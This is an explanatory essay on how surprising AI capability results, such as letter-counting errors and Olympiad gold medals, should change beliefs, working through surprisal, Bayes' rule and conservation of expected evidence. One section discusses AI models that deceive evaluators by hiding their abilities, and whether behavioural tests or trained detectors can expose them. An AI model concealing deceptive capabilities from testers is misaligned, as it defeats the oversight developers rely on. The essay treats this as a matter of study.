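# How Surprising AI Results Are Interpreted, and How Forecasts of AI Progress Can Be Scored

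## What makes an AI result surprising

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how fast it is advancing, and much of the disagreement concerns single results that were far better or far worse than somebody expected. Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT, are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In 2024, many of the best-known models gave the wrong answer, mostly two, when users asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". In July 2025, language models from two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, won gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the most prestigious contest for school-age mathematicians, by solving five of the six problems.

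Enthusiasts tended to see the medal as a sign of fast progress and the miscount as a glitch. Sceptics tended to see the miscount as a sign of immature technology and to doubt the medal. Both sides explained both results, but mostly after the fact. Judging whether either side had learned anything would require knowing what it expected beforehand.

### The miscount and the medal

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, measured how common the miscount was. They asked eight models how many times each letter appeared in each of 10,000 words, and marked a word wrong if any count was wrong. Although the instructions included the correct counts for "strawberry" as a worked example, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 17% of the words wrong, and most of the others got more than half wrong.

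The usual explanation is that language models process text as tokens, which are chunks each represented by one number, rather than as letters. GPT-4o's software cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) attributes the miscount to this. The measurements of Fu and colleagues only partly fit the explanation. Errors rose with the number of tokens in a word, but they rose more steeply with the number of repeated letters, and they had almost nothing to do with how common the word was. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, looked inside several small models that did about as well as guessing when the right answer was one, two or three. Information about the letters can be recovered from these models' early and middle stages of processing. Components near the end suppressed the correct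 answer, so at least in models of this size, the information was present but did not reach the answer.

The medal is better documented. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google DeepMind's system scored 35 of 42 points, with IMO coordinators grading its proofs by the criteria they use for students. About 8% of contestants win gold. The company's systems had reached silver a year earlier, but experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the computation took two to three days. In 2025 the system worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit.

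OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental model, whose answers three former medalists graded. The researcher Noam Brown wrote that the result was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI", in one of the staff's announcements that the blogger Simon Willison (2025) collected in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*.

### Tests and forecasts

The miscount and the medal are both capability results, meaning reported successes or failures of an AI system on a stated task or test. Most capability results come from benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines a benchmark roughly as a set of test material and a performance measure that are supposed to represent some task or ability, and that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare models. A benchmark may not represent that task or ability, and many arguments about AI progress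 are about whether it does.

Scores out of 100 are hard to compare across tests, and they stop being informative once every model scores near the top. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, introduced a different measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it. METR pays experts to do each task and times them, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

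GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that it was predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. The figure doesn't measure how long GPT-5 can work without stopping, and GPT-5's chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly software work, so the time horizon is weak evidence of how well GPT-5 would do at other kinds of work, such as running a shop.

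The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. A trend like this supplies an expectation. A new model can set a record and surprise nobody who had extended the line, while a model that merely equals its predecessor might surprise them a good deal. (The line has become harder to check at the top: since May 2026 METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.)

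A probability forecast expresses an expectation as a number between 0 and 100%, given to a stated event before the outcome is known, such as "20% that an AI system wins IMO gold by the end of 2025". In forecasting tournaments, many people answer the same questions and the organisers score their answers. A superforecaster is a person whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate. That accuracy may not carry over to a new subject.

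### Surprise as a number

Surprise is a relation between an outcome and somebody's expectation. The medal surprised many researchers at OpenAI; it cannot have surprised a person who was sure it would come. So a result surprises a forecaster, not the world, and the size of the surprise depends on the probability p that the forecaster gave to what then happened:

surprisal = −log₂(p)

Surprise is measured in bits, and each halving of an outcome's forecast probability adds one bit. A fair coin landing heads carries one bit of surprise, and two heads in a row carry two. An outcome carries zero bits if the forecaster was certain of it and infinitely many if the forecaster considered it impossible, so forecasters have good reason not to call outcomes impossible.

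Suppose that three people had each put a probability on an AI gold medal in 2025.

| Probability given to a medal | Surprisal if the medal comes | Surprisal if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 10% | 3.32 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 2% | 5.64 bits | 0.03 bits |

For the person who gave the medal a 10% chance, it is a little more surprising than three heads in a row, and for the person who gave it 2%, it is between five and six heads in a row. The proofs and the points are the same in all three cases. A high number doesn't prove that anyone's judgement was bad, since an event with a true chance of 2% still happens one time in fifty.

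The number of bits also depends on which event the forecaster was predicting. OpenAI's staff stressed that their system was a general-purpose language model that used no tools and was not designed specially for the Olympiad. A forecaster might have given a 50% chance to any AI system winning a medal, but only 10% to a system like OpenAI's winning one. The July result would then carry 1 bit of surprise for the first event and 3.32 bits for the second. Several forecasters published probabilities for an IMO gold years ahead, so this calculation can be done for the medal.

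People were surprised when a program able to draft a legal letter miscounted the three r's in "strawberry". Humans learn to count letters long before they can draft legal letters, so people expected a program with the second skill to have the first, a habit of inference that experimenters have since studied. Hardly anyone had written down a probability for this failure beforehand, and without one, its surprisal can't be computed. The surprise also wore off, and by 2026 an informed observer would half expect a miscount of this kind.

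### Four readings

After the event, people usually interpret a capability result in one of four ways.

| Result | Reading | Claim | What should follow if the claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Fast progress | The system has an ability that earlier systems lacked | Other systems succeed too, on new problems and at lower cost |
| Success | Artefact of the test | The test produced the score, through leaked answers, lenient grading or a task easier than its name | The success shrinks when the test changes |
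| Failure | Immaturity | The failure marks a lasting limit of the technology | Later and larger systems fail as well |
| Failure | Fault soon mended | The failure has a particular cause that somebody can repair | Better instructions, more computing time or the next version removes it |

All four readings are sometimes right. For the medal, the fast-progress reading has held up well. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes a compact model that scored 21 points, enough for bronze, on the 2025 IMO problems when it answered directly. With extra computation to search and to correct its drafts, it scored 35, the gold threshold. Those problems had been public for months, so contamination (the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data) is conceivable. But the model also scored 35 on the much newer 2026 problems of the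 USA Mathematical Olympiad, ten points above that contest's gold threshold. Less than a year after two big companies reached gold with special systems, a fairly small model had done the same.

The artefact reading fits a case from January 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the Erdős problems, a collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of the proofs looked like solutions to open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that Problem 397 was the same as a question in a 2012 Chinese selection test for the IMO team. The model still proved it, but it was not the first to solve the problem. Others in the batch were open but minor, and the model solved them with known methods.

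Meaningness' *How should we evaluate progress in AI?*, an essay from the era of Siri and Alexa, uses a dishwasher to show how a real result can mislead people about what else a machine can do. A 1950s television viewer who saw dirty plates and then clean ones might have pictured a two-armed robot and concluded that it could also make the bed. The plates really were clean, but the machine was a box that sprayed hot water.

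Sceptics applied this reading to OpenAI's medal too. *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, from the trade publication TechRepublic, objected that outsiders could not verify the grading. It added that OpenAI had claimed a score of over 25% for an earlier model, o3, on the advanced mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, but the research institute Epoch AI later measured about 10%. The objection was a fair reason for caution in July 2025, but it did not apply to Google DeepMind's equal score, which came from official graders. There was still some room for doubt about that score. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO checked the answers and not the system behind them, and that the company had given its model a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach IMO problems.

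Failures divide people in the same way. The best support for the immaturity reading comes from *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), in which Dai and Fan asked models to count long strings of identical items. Every model whose limit they could determine eventually lost count. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Between the oldest and newest models they tested, the median limit grew 1.6-fold, while the amount of text that models accept grew about 80-fold. Letting a model reason at length before answering produced 224 times as much output but no gain in the median case. Several years of progress have barely raised this limit, though Dai and Fan say they have not shown that it matters for other work.

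Tests with pictures give a similar result. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. The best model solved nine of them, while three human participants averaged 96.1%.

Yet other failures disappear within weeks. In evaluations on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, leading models failed to earn even a bronze medal. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports gold on the same problems, using a procedure that checks and revises a model's proofs. GPT-4o also counted the r's in "strawberry" correctly when users asked it to list the letters first and then count the r's in the list. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it replies, counted them correctly without that help in about 22 seconds.

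Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, found that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered the standard strawberry question correctly, but could still miscount when the word had an extra r or was made up. They also show signs that companies had trained their models on the strawberry question. If so, the correct answer is partly a result of that training, and the underlying weakness remained. The evidence is a handful of screenshots that Rabe and colleagues picked, so it shows that such errors occurred but not how often. Still, three of the four readings fit this example to some extent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "jagged" for this pattern, in which a model does well on some tasks and poorly on others that look no harder.

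Because each reading is sometimes right, people can always choose the one that suits their existing view. An enthusiast can attribute every success to fast progress and every failure to faults that will soon be fixed, while a sceptic can attribute the successes to artefacts and the failures to immaturity. Nobody can show either of them wrong, because each has an explanation for any result.

A person who says "just as I expected" after a medal, and would have said the same after no medal, is claiming almost no surprise in both columns of the table of surprisals. No row can look like that, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%. A forecast of 90% for a medal gives only 0.15 bits of surprise if there is one, but 3.32 bits if there isn't. The only way to guarantee no more than one bit either way is to say 50%, which amounts to having no view.

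People can avoid this problem by choosing an interpretation, and stating what it predicts, before the next result comes in. In July 2025, a sceptic who thought the medal was an artefact could have predicted that no compact model would reach the gold-medal cutoff on a new olympiad paper within a year. That prediction would have failed by the following May, and the sceptic would have had to explain why.

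## How far a surprising result should change a belief

A sceptic whose prediction about the next olympiad fails should change their mind somewhat, but one failed prediction rarely settles a large question. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the size of that change. To use it, a person has to estimate how probable the hypothesis seemed beforehand, and how probable the result would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

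### Bayes' rule and a single test

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI progress is fast and a 50% chance that it is slow. A new model is about to take a hard test. They think the model has a 40% chance of passing if progress is fast and a 10% chance if progress is slow.

In 200 such situations, progress would be fast in 100 and slow in 100. The model would pass in 40 of the fast ones and 10 of the slow ones. Of the 50 passes, 40 come with fast progress, so a person who sees a pass should raise their confidence that progress is fast from 50% to 80%. Of the 150 failures, 60 come with fast progress, so a person who sees a failure should instead lower their confidence from 50% to 40%.

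The same calculation is shorter with odds, which compare the probabilities of two hypotheses:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under the other. For a pass, it is 40% divided by 10%, or 4, so starting odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. For a failure, it is 60% divided by 90%, or two thirds, so the same starting odds become 2 to 3, a probability of 40%.

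The pass moves the belief by 30 points and the failure by only 10, because most models fail this test whether progress is fast or slow, so a failure does little to separate the two hypotheses. Failures do add up, though. If the tests are independent, three failures after a pass lower the belief to 54%, and a fourth lowers it to 44%. A second test that reuses most of the first one's questions would change the belief much less, because the first result makes the second nearly certain.

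People who start from different beliefs should move in the same direction, but they need not end up agreeing.

| Chance of fast progress before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 7% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 97% | 86% |

Even after a pass, the sceptic in the top row still thinks slow progress is more likely, and even after a failure, the enthusiast in the bottom row still thinks fast progress is more likely. Neither has made a mistake. All three people accept the same likelihood ratios. If they didn't, it would be more useful to argue about the ratios than about the result.

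A more surprising result does not always justify a larger change in belief. A pass in the example had a 25% chance overall, so it carries 2 bits of surprise. On a much harder test, a model might have a 4% chance of passing if progress is fast and a 1% chance if it is slow. A pass would then carry 5.3 bits, but the likelihood ratio would still be 4, and the belief that progress is fast would still rise to 80%. If the chance were 1% under both hypotheses, a pass would be even more surprising but would not change the belief.

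A result can also change a belief about the general state of progress a lot while changing the forecast of the next event only a little. In the main example, the chance of a pass was 25% before the test. The chance that the next model passes a similar test is 34% after a pass and 22% after a failure. Scott Alexander makes this point about pandemics in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024). He imagines a person who gives equal odds to two theories, that lab leaks cause a pandemic in 33% of decades or that they do so in 10%. Proof that COVID came from a lab should raise the probability of the first theory from 50% to about 76%, but it raises the chance of a lab-leak pandemic in the next decade only from about 21% to 27.5%.

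Alexander's argument works for people who had already given the result a sensible probability. Someone who had never imagined that a chatbot could write a proof learns more from seeing one do it, and may reasonably change their mind a lot.

### Why both outcomes cannot support the same view

In the main example the person expects a pass, and a belief of 80%, with a chance of 25%. They expect a failure, and a belief of 40%, with a chance of 75%. The weighted average is

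0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 20% + 30% = 50%

which is the belief they started with. This always happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, named the rule conservation of expected evidence in an essay of August 2007. Mathematicians had long known it under other names, and the wiki entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* lists two of them, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

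The proof takes three lines. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the result and P(H|E) for the probability of H once E is known. H is true either together with E or without it, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

By the definition of conditional probability, each part equals the belief after that outcome multiplied by the chance of the outcome:

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two possible later beliefs, and the left-hand side is the present one. Subtracting P(H) from both later beliefs gives a more useful form:

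[P(H|E) − P(H)] × P(E) = −[P(H|not E) − P(H)] × P(not E)

In the example, a 25% chance of rising by 30 points balances a 75% chance of falling by 10. The two changes can differ greatly in size, but they must go in opposite directions, so if a pass is evidence for fast progress, a failure is evidence against it.

Yudkowsky illustrated the rule with witch trials. Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, complained in 1631 that accusers treated both an evil life and a good life as proof of guilt, the latter on the grounds that witches try to seem virtuous. Each inference can sound clever on its own.

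A success can be evidence of fast AI progress only if a failure on the same test would be evidence of slower progress. If failures were equally likely under fast and slow progress, successes would be too, and neither would be evidence of the speed of progress. Many enthusiasts and sceptics about AI overlook this. An enthusiast, for example, might say that successes show fast progress and failures mean nothing.

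The enthusiast could fairly say that failures mean *little*. On the very hard test, with its 4% and 1% chances of a pass, a failure lowers the belief only from 50% to 49.2%. But the enthusiast then has to admit that most models would fail the test even if progress were fast. Alexander makes a similar calculation in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution*, about warnings that arming Ukraine could start a nuclear war. If one theory gives a 2% chance of a nuclear strike after each new weapon delivered and the other gives none, three deliveries without a strike lower belief in the first theory only from 50% to 48.5%.

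The same constraint applies to a sceptic who says that a success means little. Suppose the sceptic gives a model a 90% chance of passing a test if progress is slow and 95% if it is fast. If they start with a 50% belief in fast progress, a pass raises it to only 51%, but a failure must lower it to 33%. If they would also dismiss a failure, they should not cite failures on that test as evidence of slow progress.

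### When one result strengthens both extremes

The rule seems to fail when there are more than two hypotheses, as in a forum dispute about deceptive AI. Jermyn (2022), in *Smoke without fire is scary*, imagined a company that tests models of increasing size for the abilities they would need to deceive their developers, such as awareness of their own situation. Scores rise with size, then fall in the largest models. The largest models may be less deceptive, or they may deceive well enough to hide it. Jermyn suspected they were hiding it, because abilities rarely shrink as models grow.

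He was responding to a prompt in which the researcher Evan Hubinger wrote that if developers see the precursors of deception but "suspiciously don't see deception itself, that's evidence for deception". A commenter objected that this violated conservation of expected evidence, because seeing deception is surely evidence of deception, so not seeing it must be evidence against it.

Another commenter replied that the model might be honest, a clumsy deceiver or a skilled one. Suppose these are equally likely, and that testers always catch a clumsy deceiver, never catch a skilled one and never accuse an honest model.

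| Hypothesis | Before the test | If testers see deception (chance 1/3) | If they see none (chance 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Clumsy deceiver | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| Skilled deceiver | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Either kind of deceiver | 67% | 100% | 50% |

Seeing no deception makes both honesty and skilled deception more likely, because it rules out deception unskilled enough to be seen. The rule still holds in every row. The probability of skilled deception, for instance, has a one-third chance of falling to 0% and a two-thirds chance of rising to 50%, which averages to the 33% it started at.

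The objection was right about the sentence as written. Seeing no deception is evidence against deception in general, since the bottom row falls from 67% to 50%. The commenter who had proposed the three hypotheses agreed that the sentence was faulty on its own. Its defenders needed to say "evidence for *skilled* deception", the kind that worries them most.

The precursors can also make the claim partly right. Suppose the chance of deception is 20% at first, and that precursors are three times as likely in a deceptive model as in an honest one. Finding them raises the chance to 43%. If testers miss 60% of deceptive models, finding no deception then lowers it to 31%. The chance is still higher than it was at first, but only because of the precursors. People who treat the two findings as one can easily attribute the increase to finding no deception.

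Jermyn wanted tests that separate an honest model from a skilled deceiver, since a clean result rules out neither. One is to impair a large model, for instance by adding random disturbances. Damage should not improve a model's abilities, so if its deceptive abilities rise, it was probably hiding them. Another is to study medium-sized models, which may be only just capable of hiding anything and so more likely to make mistakes. But he conceded that a capable enough deceiver could foresee such tests, and that beyond some level of capability developers should stop trusting behavioural tests whatever the result. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio between honesty and skilled deception would then be 1. *Seamless Deception* (Ashok and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this worry. It reports that programs trained to recognise models concealing knowledge did no better than chance on models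 with more than 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

The column for detected deception is also too simple, because testers can see deception that isn't there. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares reports of scheming by AI systems with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which observers read too much into what the apes did. Francine Patterson, for example, credited the gorilla Koko with over 1,000 signs and declared that language was no longer unique to humans. If testers wrongly accuse an honest model 30% of the time, an accusation raises the chance of deception from 67% to 77%, rather than to 100%, and a clean result lowers it only to 59%.

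The same pattern can arise in arguments about progress. Suppose a company that regularly publishes test scores stops for a year. It might have nothing to show, or it might have something so good that it wants to keep it secret. The silence would then be evidence for both very slow and very fast progress, and against the ordinary progress that companies like to announce. A sceptic and an enthusiast could both justifiably grow more confident, as long as they lowered their confidence in moderate progress by the same amount and had thought, before the silence began, that a company making moderate progress would be unlikely to stop publishing.

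### Expecting to be more convinced later

Many people who tried GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023, found it impressive and became more worried about AI. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether they should have waited to see the model before worrying more. They could have predicted that better models would come, and if they could also have predicted that such models would frighten them, they had a reason to worry before GPT-4 was released.

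A person's current belief should be the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Carlsmith points out that the direction of a change is still often predictable. Somebody who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to read the result, is 99% sure of becoming more confident. They should still say 99% for now, because the likely small rise to 100% is balanced by a 1% chance of falling to zero. Likewise, the person awaiting the test in the main example is 75% sure of being less convinced of fast progress afterwards, and is right to say 50% today. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives a common version of this argument that goes too far, advising anyone who can anticipate changing their belief in a particular direction to "just go ahead and update now".

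Carlsmith's own example concerns GPT-6, which in 2023 was only an imagined future model. Suppose a person gives an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, they will put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their present estimate should be

0.80 × 50% + 0.20 × 10% = 42%

Asked today, though, the same person might say 18%, because a distant model doesn't feel frightening and they guess that they would only be at 20% after meeting it. Carlsmith shows that they could lose money this way. They would happily agree now to sell, for $30 and only if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. At 20% the ticket is worth $20. When the model arrives and they find themselves at 50%, the ticket is worth $50 and they have to part with it for $30. (Collecting the winnings would be awkward, as he admits.)

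He found the same fault in his own work. In 2021 he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these implied that he would be about 92% confident of safety if such systems existed. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that.

Nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability for something will ever become x times as high. Someone at 1% can also give at most a 10% chance to ever reaching 10%. If they gave it 20%, their later probabilities would average at least 2%, but that average has to equal their current 1%. The limit applies equally to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must be at least 99% sure of never dropping to 99%, because that drop would make their probability of avoiding catastrophe 100 times as high.

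Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect to become more confident in what they already believe, because they expect the evidence to support it. A sceptic about AI risk should expect to become less worried over the years, and should ask why if they keep becoming more worried. But he gives an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the chance of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign one mile ahead. The passenger is therefore 80% sure that in a mile they will see no sign and the risk will rise to 10%, even though they expect to survive. Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive and probably go well is in a similar position. They can expect to become slightly more worried for a while, but a jump to 50% would need further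 explanation.

All of this assumes that the later belief will be better than the present one. Someone with a fear of flying can predict that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they board, but they should not raise it beforehand. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, treats deferring to one's future self as a version of the Reflection Principle, and amends it for cases in which the future self has lost information. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement.

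People don't have settled probabilities for everything they might later learn, though the argument also assumes they do. Carlsmith imagines someone who is pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10^50, then one in 10^40, and is criticized for a ten-billion-fold change without evidence. Neither number was a carefully considered belief, so we can't conclude anything from the change. A more serious problem is that a person may discover that an old estimate was bad. The mathematics would then make a large correction look suspicious, but Carlsmith advises making it anyway and saying "oops".

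### When the forecaster's model has failed

A person who uses Bayes' rule divides belief among the hypotheses they have listed, which may all be wrong. Suppose that the model in the main example gets every question right within seconds. The person would have given this outcome a probability of 0.4% under fast progress and 0.1% under slow progress. The likelihood ratio is again 4, which by itself would suggest 80% for fast progress. But the outcome had only a 0.25% chance overall, or 8.6 bits of surprise, which is a reason to doubt both hypotheses.

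Suppose the person starts with a 5% chance that they have misunderstood the test, perhaps because its questions leaked into the training data, and that a perfect score would come up 10% of the time if they had. After a perfect score, the probability of a misunderstanding is 68%, compared with 26% for fast progress and 6% for slow progress. Fast progress is still four times as probable as slow progress, but both are less probable than they were before the result.

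Forecasts of quantities raise the same problem. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the next model's time horizon will be between two and four hours, and it turns out to be seven. For the model after that, the forecaster could raise the estimate to between five and ten hours, or widen the range to between three and twenty.

Moving the estimate makes sense if the forecaster understood what drives progress but had one input wrong, such as how much computing power the company would buy. If the reasons for the original range no longer hold, the forecaster knows less than they thought, and the next model could fall well short of the new estimate as easily as it could exceed it. A success can therefore be a reason to widen the range as well as to raise the estimate. A wider range includes both faster and slower progress, so uncertainty is not a reason to expect little progress.

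A single result outside a forecast's range can't show whether the range was too narrow or the estimate was off, because even a good 90% range misses one time in ten. Several misses are more informative. The ranges are too narrow if the misses fall on both sides, and the estimates are too high or too low if the misses all fall on one side.

### Repeated surprises in one direction

A forecaster's median estimates should be too low about half the time. If the forecaster is unbiased, the chance that six independent outcomes all exceed the medians is 1 in 64, or 1.6%. If the forecaster's medians are too low 80% of the time, the chance is 26%. The likelihood ratio is nearly 17, so someone who thought there was a 10% chance of this bias should raise that to 65% after seeing all six outcomes exceed the medians.

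That figure is correct only if the six outcomes are independent, and in AI they often aren't. One new training method can raise the scores on six tests in the same month, so a forecaster who didn't foresee the method has been surprised once rather than six times. Some forecasters of AI progress have underestimated results over several years and across different kinds of task, and those errors are harder to explain as a single surprise.

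A run of small changes in one direction doesn't by itself show a bias. The passenger on the river who sees no sign, and the person reading of an election win they were nearly sure of, both change their beliefs in the direction they predicted and by about as much. Changes suggest a bias when they are repeatedly larger than people's earlier beliefs allowed.

The forum post *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* considers the extreme case of a person who realises that almost any fact they could learn would push their belief the same way. It shows that their present belief must be wrong, and that they should change it before learning any more facts. One reader offered the planning fallacy as an everyday example. Nobody knows which setback will delay a project, but every setback makes it longer. People who would agree that some setback is likely still plan as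 if there will be none.

An AI forecaster whose forecasts have been too low six times is in a similar position. They can raise their next forecast without knowing whether the next advance will come from more computing power, better training data or a new method. If they only raise their forecasts to match each new result after it arrives, they will be too low again for the next model.

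## When a success shows ability and when a failure shows its absence

Enthusiasts who take AI successes seriously but discount failures are assuming that capable systems often fail tests and incapable ones rarely pass. That is true of some tests. On others, incapable systems often pass and capable ones rarely fail, as sceptics assume when they discount successes and take failures seriously.

### Why a success might count for more

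The enthusiast's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system has really done a task, the task is possible for that system.
2. A failure shows only that the system did not do the task on that attempt, with the instructions, tools and computing budget it had.
3. Testers try only a few of the many possible set-ups, and a better one might have produced a success.
4. So one real success settles whether the system can do the task, while a failure leaves the question open.

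Elicitation is the prompting, tools, budget and training that testers use to get a system to show what it can do. The third premise is that elicitation is often poor, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in early summer 2026, scored 13.3% on the public games.

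The cause was partly the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model remembers. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and, once the record passed 175,000 characters, deleted its oldest part, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the same model scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The company had an interest in the higher score, but the benchmark's makers later measured the same kind of effect on a newer model.

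The conclusion is narrow even if all the premises are true, because one success does not show that the system will succeed reliably or cheaply. Sceptics challenge the word "really" in the first premise, which the argument also depends on.

### Why a failure might count for more

The sceptic's argument is a mirror image:

1. A system can pass a test without the ability that the test is meant to measure, because the answers leaked, because it got lucky or because the test was faulty.
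2. Some tasks are so basic that a system with the ability would almost never fail them.
3. So a success leaves open whether the system has the ability, while a failure at a basic task shows that it doesn't.

In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, pointed out that the prompt ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google did not say how many attempts the agents needed or exactly what it counted as human help. Small operating systems are a common student project with plenty of public examples, and Google reported no check for copying. It released neither the code nor the logs. Rabanser and colleagues accept that the project adds to the evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods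 without getting stuck, but they doubt that it shows much about the ability to write new kinds of software.

Teachers often rely on the second premise. If a student recites a difficult proof but can't say what the theorem means, the teacher concludes that the student memorised the proof. The premise is weaker for AI systems, because what is basic for a person may not be basic for a model. For example, a model that miscounts the letters in "strawberry" may still understand the word.

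### The two rates that decide between them

The enthusiast and the sceptic disagree about two rates. The hit rate is the chance that a system with the ability passes the test, and the false-pass rate is the chance that a system without it passes. The enthusiast assumes a false-pass rate near zero, and the sceptic assumes a hit rate near 100% on basic tasks. Together the two rates give the likelihood ratio for a pass or a failure.

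Suppose somebody starts with a 50% belief that a system has some ability.

| Test | Hit rate | False-pass rate | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard test | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Easy test | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |

If 100 capable systems and 100 incapable ones take both tests, the capable systems account for 60 of the 70 passes and 40 of the 130 failures on the hard test. On the easy test, they account for 95 of the 135 passes but only 5 of the 65 failures.

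On the hard test, a pass raises the belief by 36 points and a failure lowers it by 19, so the enthusiast is right to give successes more weight. On the easy test, a pass raises it by 20 points and a failure lowers it by 42, so the sceptic is right to give failures more weight. By conservation of expected evidence, whichever result a person thinks is less likely should change their belief more.

Unreported attempts can make a success much weaker evidence of ability. Suppose a company runs the hard test ten times and announces a success if the system passes at least once. A capable system will almost certainly pass at least once, but if the attempts are independent, an incapable one has a 65% chance of doing so too. The announcement should then raise the belief that the system is capable from 50% to only 61%, rather than to the 86% that a success on a single run would justify. Ten independent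 failures would lower it to almost zero. But if a bad harness caused the first failure, it probably caused the other nine too, so the ten failures are not much stronger evidence than one.

Testers can't observe either rate directly, but they can estimate both. To check the hit rate, they can give the test to people who clearly have the ability and see how many pass. To check the false-pass rate, they can rewrite the questions so that memorised answers no longer help.

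### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the way that capacity shows on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), by Millière and Rathkopf, illustrates it with one student who lacks competence but performs well by cheating, and another who knows the material but fails because of anxiety.

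Psychologists who study people accept that someone can succeed at a task without having the ability it tests, or fail despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers who study language models almost always use this distinction between performance and ability to explain away successes, and rarely to explain failures. They say this one-sidedness, unless justified, suggests anthropocentric bias, a tendency to overlook abilities that do not take a human form. They suspect it comes from a reasonable wish to avoid the opposite error of seeing human qualities in machines.

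*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Firestone's 2020 argument that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence from performance. The survey gives an example from false-belief tests, which check whether someone understands that another person can believe something untrue. A model that has not been trained to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format. It may still assign a higher probability to the right continuation of the story than to the wrong one, which is some evidence of competence.

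People can also compare a model with an idealised human. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes researchers who expect near-perfect scores from a model on tests of grammar but ignore the mistakes people make on the same tests. A fair comparison would test models and people under matched conditions and either count such mistakes for both or excuse them for both.

One objection is that the distinction can excuse any failure, because an enthusiast can always say that the model has the competence but something got in the way. That explanation is useful only if the enthusiast also names the obstacle and predicts that removing it will remove the failure. OpenAI did this when it blamed two settings for the ARC-AGI-3 score, changed them and got a higher score. The new score was 38.3%, so the settings explained only part of the failure.

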